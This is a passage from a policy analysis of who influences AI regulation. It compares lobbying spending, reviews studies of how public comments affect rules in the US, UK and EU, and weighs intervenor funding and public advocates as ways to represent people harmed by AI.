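### Lobbying dollars per person

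Recorded music and low-income people judged by automated systems make a useful comparison because some spending figures exist for both. The RIAA spent $2,115,480 on its own lobbying operation in the first quarter of 2025, according to the legislative tracking service Legis1, and $1.9 million in the second. At that rate, it would spend about $8 million a year. This estimate excludes outside firms' reports to avoid double counting.

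Artists make up 1.6 percent of American workers, according to the government statistics that Imbue cites. In a workforce of about 170 million, that is about 2.7 million people. Counting all of them favours the other side of the comparison, because most do not make records.

Nobody publishes a total for lobbying on behalf of people judged by automated systems. One national civil rights organisation reported spending $50,000 on all its federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, or $200,000 a year at that rate. If ten organisations each spent that much, and spent it all on automated decisions, the total would be $2 million a year for the 92 million people in TechTonic Justice's estimate.

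| | Yearly spending | People | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record companies' association, for all artists | $8.0 million | 2.7 million | $3.00 |
| Recording Academy, for all artists | $480,000 | 2.7 million | $0.18 |
| Ten civil rights groups, for low-income people | $2 million | 92 million | $0.02 |

On these assumptions, the RIAA spends nearly 140 times as much per person as civil rights groups do. The RIAA's figure rises to $30 if only one artist in ten earns money from recordings, and the civil rights groups' figure rises to 11 cents if they spend $10 million on automated decisions. To match the RIAA's $3 per person, civil rights groups would need about $270 million a year, more than twice the record amount lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025.

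The gap is much smaller if the comparison counts people harmed instead of people exposed. If automated decisions wrongly hurt one in 100 of the 92 million, the $2 million comes to a little over $2 for each person harmed, close to the artists' $3. But nobody knows the true share, and the artists' figure also counts some who have lost nothing.

The RIAA's money belongs to record companies, so dividing it among artists makes the artists look better represented than they are. The Recording Academy is closer to musicians and spends about a seventeenth as much. The table's 18-cent figure for the Academy leaves out spending by musicians' unions and royalty collectors such as ASCAP, so the total for creators' own groups must be higher. All of these filings also cover subjects other than AI, and none counts lawsuits, which may help either group more than lobbying does.

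### Whether proxies speak accurately

At least two groups speak for authors, and they disagree. The Authors Guild campaigns for writers who want control over their work and payment for its use. Authors Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) thanks universities for supporting its work "with and on behalf of academic authors in support of fair use", the doctrine AI companies rely on. Both may represent their own supporters well, since a novelist lives on sales while a professor has a salary and wants to be read. An official who hears from only one group and takes its position as the view of all authors misunderstands much of the profession.

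People who share a background with a group may not share its opinions. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 100 people Time magazine named as influential in AI with those of 330 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Influential women and people of colour often held different views from women and people of colour in the public sample. Among the influential people, those who were younger, academics or not billionaires held views closer to the public's.

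The study tests proxies only indirectly, because few of the 100 people on Time's list claimed to speak for anyone, and 43 were chief executives or founders. Their views came from magazine interviews about their careers, whereas the public answered direct questions about hopes and fears. The sample of 330 included only a few dozen people from some ethnic groups. This evidence is too weak to support the abstract's suggestion that influential people call for regulation to distract from making money. Still, the study gives officials a reason to ask the people concerned, even when they have a panel of varied experts.

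The same study offers some support for groups that warn about catastrophic risk, since the public sample feared that AI would get out of control. But in the comments that Imbue analysed, uncontrollable systems came up much less often than jobs and copyright. The two results need not conflict, because most people in a survey can share a worry that few of them would write to the Commerce Department about, and artists had a more immediate reason to write. Judging a proxy by public opinion would therefore give a different answer depending on whether one used the survey or the comments.

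Whether advocates represent a group's views is hardest to check for people judged by automated systems, because many do not know that they belong to the group. A charity may ask for a ban when the people it speaks for would prefer a quicker appeal. Someone who relies on automatic Medicaid renewal might object to an advocate's request that a caseworker review every file, if that meant waiting three months. Nothing suggests that TechTonic Justice or Color Of Change wants this, but if either did, the people it speaks for could not easily tell it that they disagreed.

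A proxy that interviews or surveys the people affected, publishes the disagreements and lets them correct its proposals deserves more trust than one that relies on its staff's convictions. Legal aid lawyers have an advantage because they meet clients every day, though they mostly meet people whose cases went wrong. Future people can't be consulted, so their advocates can only argue that nobody would choose extinction. That is a good argument against catastrophe, but it gives little guidance on how much delay or cost to accept to make catastrophe less likely.

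### People who gain from AI

Strict rules would also harm some people who have no lobbyist. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave American users $97 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month, and applied the average answer, $98, to about 82 million adult users. Such answers are rough, and a few enthusiasts can pull the average up, but users would have a large stake even if the true total were a tenth of that.

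If a strict rule made the tools 1 percent less useful, the average user would lose about $12 a year, and all users together about $960 million. Users are also a diffuse group, and by Olson's logic hardly any would write a comment to save $12.

Companies are sometimes on users' side. A firm that sells a chatbot will pay lobbyists to keep it on the market, but it has less reason to lobby for lower prices or better privacy. Other beneficiaries have nobody on their side. A patient who would have been cured by a delayed medicine will never know that the delay mattered, and a job applicant will never know that fair software would have chosen them over a prejudiced manager's favourite. Some of the future people whom safety groups want to protect would also benefit from earlier AI discoveries.

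This objection is strongest against broad rules, such as a requirement for official approval before any new model goes on sale. It is much weaker against an audit of hiring software or a ban on using AI to undress people in photographs, which would take little away from someone who uses AI to write letters. The same person can also both gain and lose from AI. A job applicant may use a chatbot to improve a CV and then be rejected by another company's screening tool, and would probably want officials to protect the chatbot and restrain the screening tool.

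## Whose requests end up in the rules

Few American AI dockets have led to a binding rule, so most of the evidence on whether officials do what commenters ask comes from other fields, such as pollution, transport and finance. Researchers in those fields have compared thousands of comments with the rules that followed. The larger studies mostly find that businesses get more of what they ask for than other commenters do, though officials may have agreed with the businesses from the start.

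### Requests and outcomes in other fields

Early studies found that business had little advantage. Golden and West argued that agencies make few major changes after the comment period, according to Yackee's 2019 review, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*. If so, no commenter has much influence at that stage.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. A charity that comments may therefore limit what companies get, even if it doesn't get the changes it asks for.

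Something similar happens at a later, less public stage, when the White House reviews regulations sent by agencies. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these regulations. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied, but the same was not true of public interest groups.

*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces requests made in over 6,600 letters about 25 rules on how companies are run, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and completed between 2007 and 2023. Listed companies asked for less oversight of managers or more freedom for them in more than 96 percent of their letters, compared with 8.4 percent of letters from individuals. The team identified which letters the SEC cited when explaining each change and checked whether the change matched what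 the writer had requested. A company's letter received 69 percent more citations than an academic's. It also led to about 0.35 more favourable changes, after subtracting unfavourable ones, or roughly one extra change for every three letters.

Counting citations alone would overstate a company's influence. Love's study covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, and about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues note that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

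Groups with little money seem to do worse. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a chapter of a longer study, covers a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Tribal governments and community groups from polluted areas were among the least likely to get the substantive changes they asked for. The study's concluding chapter suggests that mass campaigns work mostly by attracting members of Congress, since coalitions with more of them on their side win more often. But a subject already in the news could attract both campaigners and politicians.

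Historians give a more hopeful account. The interest groups they credit with major changes in American policy are often advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014). Historians mostly write about important laws, while the studies of comments deal with details that few people read. Advocacy groups may therefore have the most influence on laws, and companies on the details that follow.

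### Why a match does not prove influence

Officials may have planned a change before anyone asked for it, and experienced lobbyists tend to ask for things they think they can get. Both make lobbyists look more influential than they are. Lobbyists can also look less influential than they are. A company that asks for a three-year delay because it hopes for one year will look as if it failed when it gets the one year it wanted.

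Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, show that a match between comments and revisions can be misleading evidence of influence. They divided 29 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency into 12,243 separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and checked which ones the agency revised. It revised 69 percent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 percent of the others. The comments may have caused this difference, but people may also have commented more on rules that the agency was going to revise heavily anyway, and the data cannot rule that out.

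Within a single rulemaking, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for heavily discussed duties, though the data are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to nearly triple the odds. Most revisions were to duties that nobody had commented on. The agency revised duties about as often when commenters supported them (68 percent) as when they opposed them (62 percent). If officials simply did as commenters asked, they should have revised the opposed duties more often.

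Some of the changes agencies make in response to comments are minor. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies changed something on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change in policy. Fan and Yao found that organisations' comments were concentrated on duties the agency only reworded, though they had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it.

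Du and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that company letters matched the SEC's final rule without having influenced it. This could happen if the SEC proposed a rule stricter than it wanted, planning to soften it later, which they call "regulatory theater". If investors had expected the softening, share prices should not have moved much when the final rule came out. But over three days, shares in companies whose letters the SEC cited for a change that favoured managers fell 0.7 percent, while shares in the other companies that had asked for such changes rose 0.7 percent.

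This makes it unlikely that the SEC had a plan everyone expected. But it could have had a plan it kept to itself, or a private meeting could have mattered more than the letter. Du and colleagues treat the letters as the visible part of a company's effort to influence the SEC. Yackee similarly warns in her review that researchers in this field find it hard to say what caused what, because they have mostly observed events rather than run experiments. Her own study of 36 Transportation Department rules found that business influenced some of them but did not dominate.

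### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, four months after public comments closed. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the plan with those comments. They identified the subjects each kind of commenter wrote about using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Individuals were most concerned about AI's effect on life, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

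A plan can cover the same subject as a company's letter without granting what the company asked for. Carvão and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic both wrote about export controls but wanted opposite things. A plan that discusses export controls will therefore overlap with both companies' letters. The IAPP's comparison is more useful here because it checked the plan against what about 755 organisations had asked for.

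| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Many organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University, Amazon and Google | Investment in both |
| More power and data centres | Many organisations | Both, plus faster permits and fewer environmental rules |
| Keep the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks | Many organisations | The framework stays, without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
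| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations, including some that wanted lighter rules | Almost nothing |
| Protection of copyright | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | Nothing |
| Action against "woke AI" | A few organisations | A top priority |

Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*, called the plan "written by and for tech billionaires". The table supports part of that criticism, since companies that build AI got data centres and almost no new duties. However, OpenAI and Google had also asked the government to defend their right to train on copyrighted work, and the plan doesn't mention copyright. President Trump took their side in a speech that day.

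The White House's own aims explain the plan at least as well as the comments do. In January 2025, before anyone had commented, Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order and told officials to write a plan that would keep America dominant in AI. Companies that wanted faster development were therefore asking for something he had already promised, while most individuals wanted him to change his mind.

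### The Copyright Office's report

Creators did better with the U.S. Copyright Office, which released a pre-publication version of the part of its report on AI training on May 9, 2025. It concluded that training on copyrighted work would sometimes be fair use and sometimes not. Research was more likely to qualify, and a company was less likely to if it used huge numbers of works, especially pirated ones, to make commercial products that compete with the originals.

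About 89 percent of the comments had been negative about AI, but the report only partly favored the people who wrote them. Many creators wanted a clear statement that developers always need permission, and many developers wanted one that they never do, but the office made neither statement. It did accept an argument that mattered to creators, that a flood of AI-made songs or novels could harm the market for human ones even if no single output copied anything. But it recommended leaving licensing to the market for the time being instead of proposing the new law some creators had hoped for.

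The number of negative comments probably had little to do with this, because the office was interpreting a statute, and its meaning doesn't depend on how many people object. Detailed legal submissions could have helped, and publishers, record companies and authors' groups had lawyers to write them.

The day after the release, the White House dismissed the office's head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter. Democrats in Congress linked the dismissal to the report. The timing fits, but Trump had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days earlier, so he may have wanted to replace the library's leaders anyway. Perlmutter sued, and in September 2025 an appeals court let her stay on while the case continued. In January 2026 the Supreme Court put off deciding whether to remove her until it had ruled on related cases.

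The office still lists the report as a pre-publication version and says it expects no substantive changes in the final one. But the report doesn't bind courts, which decide what counts as fair use, so even though creators persuaded the government's experts of part of their case, they still have to argue it before judges.

### The British copyright consultation

The British government named its preferred option before asking the public. In December 2024 it proposed letting developers train AI models on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. It received more than 11,500 responses by February 2025. In the government's tally, 88 percent wanted developers to get a licence in every case and 3 percent supported its proposal.

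According to the government's progress report, quoted in *Dream machine* (2026), supporters of the proposal were "particularly concentrated among AI developers and large technology companies". *Dream machine*, which is sympathetic to creators, rejects the idea that a few large interest groups produced the result. Writers, musicians, photographers and journalists replied, as did people outside the creative industries who didn't want developers to train on their blogs or family photos.

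The creators were organised, however. Professional bodies such as the Society of Authors replied, newspapers ran a joint campaign on their front pages, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. The House of Lords voted several times to make developers disclose what they had trained on, which held up a government bill for weeks. The Commons rejected those amendments, but ministers had to promise a report on copyright and AI.

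In that March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the American cases, because officials had put their preference in writing and abandoned it after the public objected. The change doesn't show which part of the campaign persuaded them, and the 88 percent tally may have mattered less than the newspapers or the votes in the Lords.

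Creators stopped the change they feared but did not win a duty on developers to obtain licences and disclose their training data. This outcome is common when two organised groups want opposite things. Stopping a government from acting is also easier than making it act, so people who need a new protection, such as job applicants, have a harder task.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission moved towards industry's positions in its Digital Omnibus proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the proposal, article by article, with position papers from large technology companies and their associations. They concluded that the Commission had adopted the companies' main messages, including the claim that data protection holds back growth and innovation. They also reported that Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times in the current term,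 up from once in the previous term, and that the Omnibus was a priority in those meetings.

The comparison shows agreement between the Commission and the companies. Showing influence would also require a count of what companies requested and didn't get, and of what other groups requested and did get. The two campaign groups were looking for signs of industry influence, so they had little reason to list the companies' failed requests.

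The Commission said it delayed the rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules, which made it hard for companies to prepare. These problems were real. The standards committee, for example, had missed its original 2025 deadline.

The order of events is stronger evidence of influence than the matching texts are. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models, which the companies had also wanted. The companies may have prompted the change, but so may pressure from the US government, requests from member states, or more bad news about the standards.

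Parliament and the member states changed the proposal before they agreed on it in 2026. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers set fixed dates of December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. They also kept a requirement, which the Commission had wanted to drop, that companies publicly register systems they have decided are not high-risk.

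Lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after Grok had produced huge numbers of them in public. The same law made job applicants wait sixteen months longer for protection. Neither the targets of sexual deepfakes nor job applicants have much money, but the deepfakes had been on front pages for weeks, while newspapers could not show wrongful rejections by software in a picture.

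### Three wins against richer opponents

The Senate's vote on state AI laws is the best-known American case in which money didn't decide the outcome. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Large technology companies and investors supported it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and much of the music industry. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which has a large country music industry, agreed to a shorter ban and then changed her mind. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

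That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even senators who had argued for the ban voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Its supporters also tried again through the executive branch, where they didn't need a Senate vote. Three weeks after the vote, the White House told agencies in its Action Plan to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund that state, as the IAPP reported. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money.

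An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the opponents kept much of what they had won. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws, except those on child safety and data centres. It made no exception for laws on discrimination by software, and it singled out Colorado's, which covers hiring, for criticism.

Opponents of data centres won more directly. On November 3, 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited bills, water use and air pollution.

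These results are hard to attribute to a rich lobby, and no official had to interpret what voters wanted. But each measure covers only one place, so a company that loses in one town can try another.

The third win was SB 243, a California law on *companion chatbots*, which simulate friends or partners. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. It requires companies to set up a procedure for users who mention suicide, remind children that they are talking to a machine, and keep sexual material away from them. Families can sue if a company breaks the law. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot, spoke in favour of the bill.

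It was a partial victory, as legislators weakened the bill and Common Sense Media and some other child-safety groups then withdrew their support. These groups preferred a stricter bill, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the company offering them could show that the chatbots would not cause certain harms. Technology companies lobbied hard against that bill, and Newsom vetoed it, saying it could end up banning children from using such tools entirely.

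### What the wins have in common

The table compares the three wins with a defeat. SB 7, another California bill from 2025, would have required employers to tell workers when software helps make decisions about them and to involve a person in any firing. Unions sponsored it, business groups opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in the same round of decisions.

| | Visible victims | Organised allies | Who decided | Where |
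|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on state laws | Children and musicians | State officials, charities, music industry | Senators, in a recorded vote | Washington |
| Data-centre measures | Neighbours | Residents' groups | Voters | Towns and counties |
| Chatbot law | Bereaved families | Parents and some charities | Legislators, then the governor | State |
| SB 7 (vetoed) | Few | Unions | Legislators, then the governor | State |

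In all three wins, the public could see the victims, and their allies were already organised or could easily meet. A local venue helped with the data centres, but it can't be essential, because another of the wins came in the US Senate. A recorded vote isn't enough, since legislators passed SB 7 and the stricter chatbot bill in recorded votes before one person vetoed them.

Visible victims may get a group some protection, but not the protection it wants. The stricter chatbot bill failed even though it had the same grieving parents behind it as SB 243. SB 7 failed too, perhaps because it had few victims whom voters would recognise, though it had strong allies. The bills Newsom vetoed would have cost companies more.

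These comparisons can suggest an explanation but not test it. The three wins were chosen because the side with less money won. A fair test would have to cover every AI proposal with visible victims, including those that died in committee without press coverage.

### How much of each view survives

The evidence that the people harmed by AI are left out of rulemaking is strongest for technical rules that get little publicity. Companies won more changes than others at the SEC, business lobbying was associated with changes during the White House's late-stage review, and European job applicants lost sixteen months of protection. The evidence is weak for a general claim about people with less money, since British creators made the government give up its chosen policy and small towns beat some of the richest companies in the world.

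The opposing view, that voters and rivals protect scattered groups, explains those wins well. It also explains why the executive order spared state laws on children and data centres, since voters care about both. But this protection extends only to issues that voters notice. The order made no similar exception for laws protecting people whom hiring software rejects, even though state attorneys general and charities had defended those laws.

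This evidence gives less support to the view that large companies use their money to get strict rules. In the SEC study, listed companies nearly always wanted less oversight. In Europe, large companies asked for delay, and in California they fought the stricter chatbot bill. None of these cases measures how a rule's costs fell on large and small firms, so they don't show whether strict rules harm big companies less than startups, which is a narrower complaint.

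### A study that could separate influence from agreement

A better study would include requests that officials never saw. Charities already have plenty of these, because they can't afford to comment on every provision they care about. Several charities could list all the changes they want in a set of proposed rules, then draw lots to decide which requests to submit. Officials would, on average, have the same prior views of the submitted and unsubmitted requests, so any difference in how often those changes appeared in the final rules would be due to the comments.

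If 30 percent of the charities' submitted requests and 22 percent of their unsubmitted ones ended up in the final rules, the comments would account for 8 percentage points. The other 22 would come from regulators already agreeing with the requests or from somebody else's efforts. Comparing only the comments with the final rules would make the charities appear responsible for all 30.

The study would need about 290 requests in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent, and more if many requests came from the same rule. The people judging whether a change had happened should not know which requests the charities had submitted. The researchers would also need to check whether anyone else had made the same requests, because duplicates would shrink the difference between the two sets.

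Researchers could draw lots a second time to decide which of the submitted requests get help from a lawyer or a data analyst. This would show whether money makes a comment more persuasive. Companies would have little reason to leave their own requests to chance, so to measure their influence, researchers would probably have to look for events outside a company's control that suddenly reduced its access, such as the departure of an official who used to work with its lobbyist, and see whether its requests then succeeded less often. Few agencies are currently writing enough binding AI rules for either study, so the first results would probably come from another field.

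## Paying for the representation of people who cannot pay

If people harmed by AI can't afford a lawyer or a statistician, a government could pay for one. Regulators of electricity, insurance and consumer products have done something like this for decades. Some reimburse outside groups for their costs, some employ a permanent advocate, and some give grants to charities. Two American scholars have also proposed giving legislators public money to hire their own experts.

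### Intervenor funding in California

*Intervenor funding* pays the costs of groups that represent the public in regulatory proceedings. The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets what private utilities may charge, has offered it since 1981. A group that wants its costs back files a notice within 30 days of the first conference in a case, takes part in the case, and submits a claim within 60 days of the decision. A judge employed by the commission checks the group's timesheets and hourly rates. If the commission approves the claim, the utility usually pays it and recovers the money through customers' bills.

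The group must represent customers and show "significant financial hardship". An organisation can show hardship by demonstrating that each member's economic interest is small compared with the cost of taking part effectively. This nearly puts Komesar's rule into law, since the programme pays when no single customer has enough at stake to act alone.

The group must also have made a "substantial contribution", which means its work helped the commission decide, even if the group lost. In 2008 the commission approved a power line near San Diego, and the next year it awarded $461,000 to Rancho Peñasquitos Concerned Citizens, which residents had formed to fight new lines in that one case.

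From 2008 to 2012 the commission awarded $25.5 million on 337 claims, about $5 million a year, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013). In 80 percent of cases it paid less than the group had asked for. The auditor concluded that the programme had brought in a variety of interests, including disabled customers and people on low incomes, and that some could not have taken part without it.

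The programme may also save customers far more than it costs. In one case the commission paid a group $784,000 and estimated that the group's work had saved customers $354 million. Such estimates are generous, because a utility may ask for more than it expects to get, and other parties may have made the same objections. But even if the group was responsible for only 1 percent of the saving, customers got back more than four times what they paid.

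### Late payment and frequent flyers

California pays only after a case ends, so a group has to finance years of work without knowing whether it will get the money back. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports that one organisation calculated an average wait of about 30 months between the start of a case and payment. Some groups borrow at 9 or 10 percent in the meantime. At 9.5 percent, a two-year loan of $100,000 costs $19,000 in interest, and the commission's interest on overdue awards covers only a fraction of that. One group brought its banker to a meeting to show what the delays were doing to its finances.

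State law gives the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) 75 days to decide a claim for intervenor compensation. The CPUC met that deadline for 6 percent of claims between 2008 and 2012. In 2016 it said it had largely cleared the backlog, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*. But in August 2026, the CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) still listed at least five undecided claims that the Green Power Institute had filed between November 2024 and February 2025, worth about $770,000 in all. In 2011 the institute got all of its revenue from intervenor compensation awards.

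A few experienced groups get most of the money. Ten groups received 84 percent of the awards in the five years the auditor reviewed, and The Utility Reform Network (TURN) alone received half. TURN was awarded another $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024, according to an Orange County Register article quoted on TURN's website. Westbrook and colleagues call such groups "frequent flyers". One of their interviewees said that customers about to have their electricity cut off often go unrepresented even where funding exists.

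Awards are even more concentrated in a separate California programme for challenges to insurance prices. Consumer Watchdog received $1.43 million in 2025, or 97 percent of the awards, according to Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. The group's founder wrote the ballot measure that created the programme. An insurers' association told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that the arrangement "rewards delay over real solutions". Consumer Watchdog blames the state for the delay. It said the payments covered work going back to 2021 and that the difficulty of getting paid keeps other groups away, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026).

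Both complaints could be right. An advocate who charges by the hour has some reason to prolong a case, and only an organisation with savings can wait years for its fee. Experience also helps. One person interviewed by Westbrook and colleagues liked having outside groups in a case but said "it does slow everything down when the intervenors don't know the process". Replacing TURN with newcomers every year would spread the money more evenly but would probably win less for customers.

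### How other states pay

*Powering Participation* counts thirteen states with active programmes for utility cases. The Environmental Defense Fund published it with the energy nonprofit Gridworks, and has an interest in the funding because it also helps communities take part in such cases. The table compares five of the programmes.

| State | Limit on awards | When the money arrives | Who decides |
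|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | After the case | The commission and its judges |
| Michigan | About $2.1 million a year for all groups | As costs arise, with 15% held back until a final report | An independent board |
| Connecticut | $1.2 million a year, $300,000 per case, $100,000 per group in each case | After the case, or earlier in special hardship | The commission |
| Minnesota | $50,000 per group in each case, $200,000 per group each year | After the case | The commission |
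| Idaho | $40,000 per case, shared by all groups | After the case | The commission |

Small differences in the rules can determine whether anyone uses a programme. Nobody applied in Maine while the state paid only at the end of a case. Since 1996, Colorado law has required a group seeking payment to offer a different view from the state's consumer advocate and to help the commission materially. The commission has never granted a request. Alaska has received three requests since 1980 and refused them all.

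Michigan's programme has the most favourable figures. In 2024 its board gave five organisations $2.1 million for work on 15 cases. In one of those cases DTE, an electricity company, asked to raise household rates by 13.9 percent and got 6.38 percent. The board's report credits two groups with savings of $19.6 million each in that case, apparently counting the same savings twice. The attorney general also fights rate increases, with about $1.9 million a year from the same fund, so it is hard to tell whose work produced the savings.

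Several states have recently made it easier for groups to get paid. In 2025 Illinois dropped a requirement that groups win on an issue before they could claim payment. Oregon began an agreement in January 2026 to fund organisations that represent poorer customers or communities with heavy pollution. Massachusetts opened its programme in July 2026 and can advance up to 20 percent of a grant. These changes could help people who face higher bills because of data centres. However, all thirteen programmes deal with utilities or energy projects, so a group could get paid to analyse a data centre's power contract but not an employer's hiring software.

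### The federal programme that ended

In 1975, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, became the first major federal regulator with explicit power to fund outside participants. It had neither asked for this power nor expected it, as the legal scholar Barry Boyer explained in *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (1981). The FTC could pay the legal fees, expert fees and other costs of people who could not afford to take part in its rulemakings and whose interests would otherwise go unrepresented.

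The programme was small. The law let the FTC spend up to $1 million a year, but Congress authorised less. The GAO's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979) lists $500,000 for each of the first three years it covers and $750,000 for the fourth. An official expected to use no more than half of the $750,000. That same year ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that the FTC was running the programme faithfully and efficiently.

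Senator Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, objected in 1980 that the FTC paid groups that then appeared before it and praised its plans. He said he had found "far more personal interest and far less 'public interest'" than the law allowed. Reason's *Kept Critics* (1981) reprinted his speech for its libertarian readers, with a warning that their taxes were paying for lobbyists who wanted more regulation. By the early 1980s the payments had effectively stopped.

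One of the two objections in Simpson's complaint was that taxpayers should not have to finance opinions they reject. The objection is reasonable, but customers of a regulated utility already pay for one side of the argument, because the utility can recover the cost of its lawyers and experts through its rates. Buyers of hiring software also help pay for the vendor's lobbyists, although they can switch to another vendor.

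His other objection, that a group will flatter an agency that pays it, is harder to answer when the agency chooses whom to fund. Wisconsin's utility commissioners make that choice, and advocates there told Westbrook and colleagues that the commissioners' politics affected whether environmental groups counted as representing the public. Michigan reduces this risk by giving the decision to a board whose members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups that want grants. Legislators can still stop funding a programme that has such a board.

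### A public advocate

Most states also have an office that represents utility customers, often inside the attorney general's department. Taxpayers or utility customers pay for it, and the people it represents don't have to apply or know it exists. Such an office serves people who are unaware of a harm better than intervenor funding does, because its officials can look for problems without waiting for a complaint.

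State law gives California's ratepayer office the goal of obtaining the lowest possible rate consistent with reliable and safe service. In 2012 it had 137 authorised posts and took part in 176 proceedings. If each post cost $150,000, an invented figure, the office would have cost about $21 million a year, roughly four times what the commission was paying outside groups.

Between 2009 and 2011, even an office of this size reviewed only 58 percent, by value, of the accounts in which large energy companies tracked certain costs to charge to customers, according to the California State Auditor (2014). Accounts worth $37.6 billion went unreviewed.

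Public advocates have helped write rules on who pays for data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The order was based on a settlement signed by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents households. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported a rival settlement. Indiana's consumer counsellor reached a settlement on similar terms, which several technology companies also signed.

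Such orders cover only part of the problem. Ohio's order protects households from the cost if a data centre uses less power than it promised, but not from the higher price of reserve capacity across the PJM market. The details are also technical enough to discourage most residents from taking part. In October 2025, for example, California's commission approved an $85.9 million connection for a data centre in San Jose. To keep other customers from having to cover the cost, it limited the developer's yearly refunds to 75 percent of the net revenue the centre brings in, according to Energy Central's *CPUC Voting Meeting Results from October 30, 2025*.

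A public advocate on AI policy would have a less obvious client than a ratepayer advocate does. Most households want lower electricity bills, but authors disagree about copyright, and someone who has lost a job to a chatbot may want different rules from someone who uses one to write letters. An office that had to represent all of them would need to choose between their interests or say very little. It would probably work best with a narrow duty, such as representing people whom automated systems assess for jobs, loans and benefits. Outside groups could still help such an office. California's acting ratepayer advocate told the auditor that these groups bring extra expertise and sometimes raise issues that the office doesn't address.

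### Grants for a permanent seat

A government can also fund groups to attend all of a body's meetings, which helps when the body's work has no clear beginning or end. State insurance regulators in the United States do this through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Consumer advocates apply for a two-year term, and a board of trustees chooses among them. A state insurance commissioner chaired that board in 2009, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Chief Dilweg Honored by Consumer Advocates* (2009). Representatives attend three national meetings a year and others online. The NAIC named 23 funded representatives for 2026.

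The programme mostly pays expenses, so representatives have to earn a living elsewhere, whereas insurers' lobbyists are paid for their work. In 2009 its whole budget was $120,000. Birny Birnbaum, one of the representatives, said in PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers* (2009) that this was less than one industry lobbyist's salary. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who was also a funded representative, said that most representatives could not spend much time on the work between meetings.

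Schwarcz later compared public advocates with funded outside groups in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* (2013) and described both as ways to limit capture, including information capture. His point about time suggests that travel money alone is a weak defence against information capture, because a representative who travels to three meetings a year has little chance to test an insurer's model.

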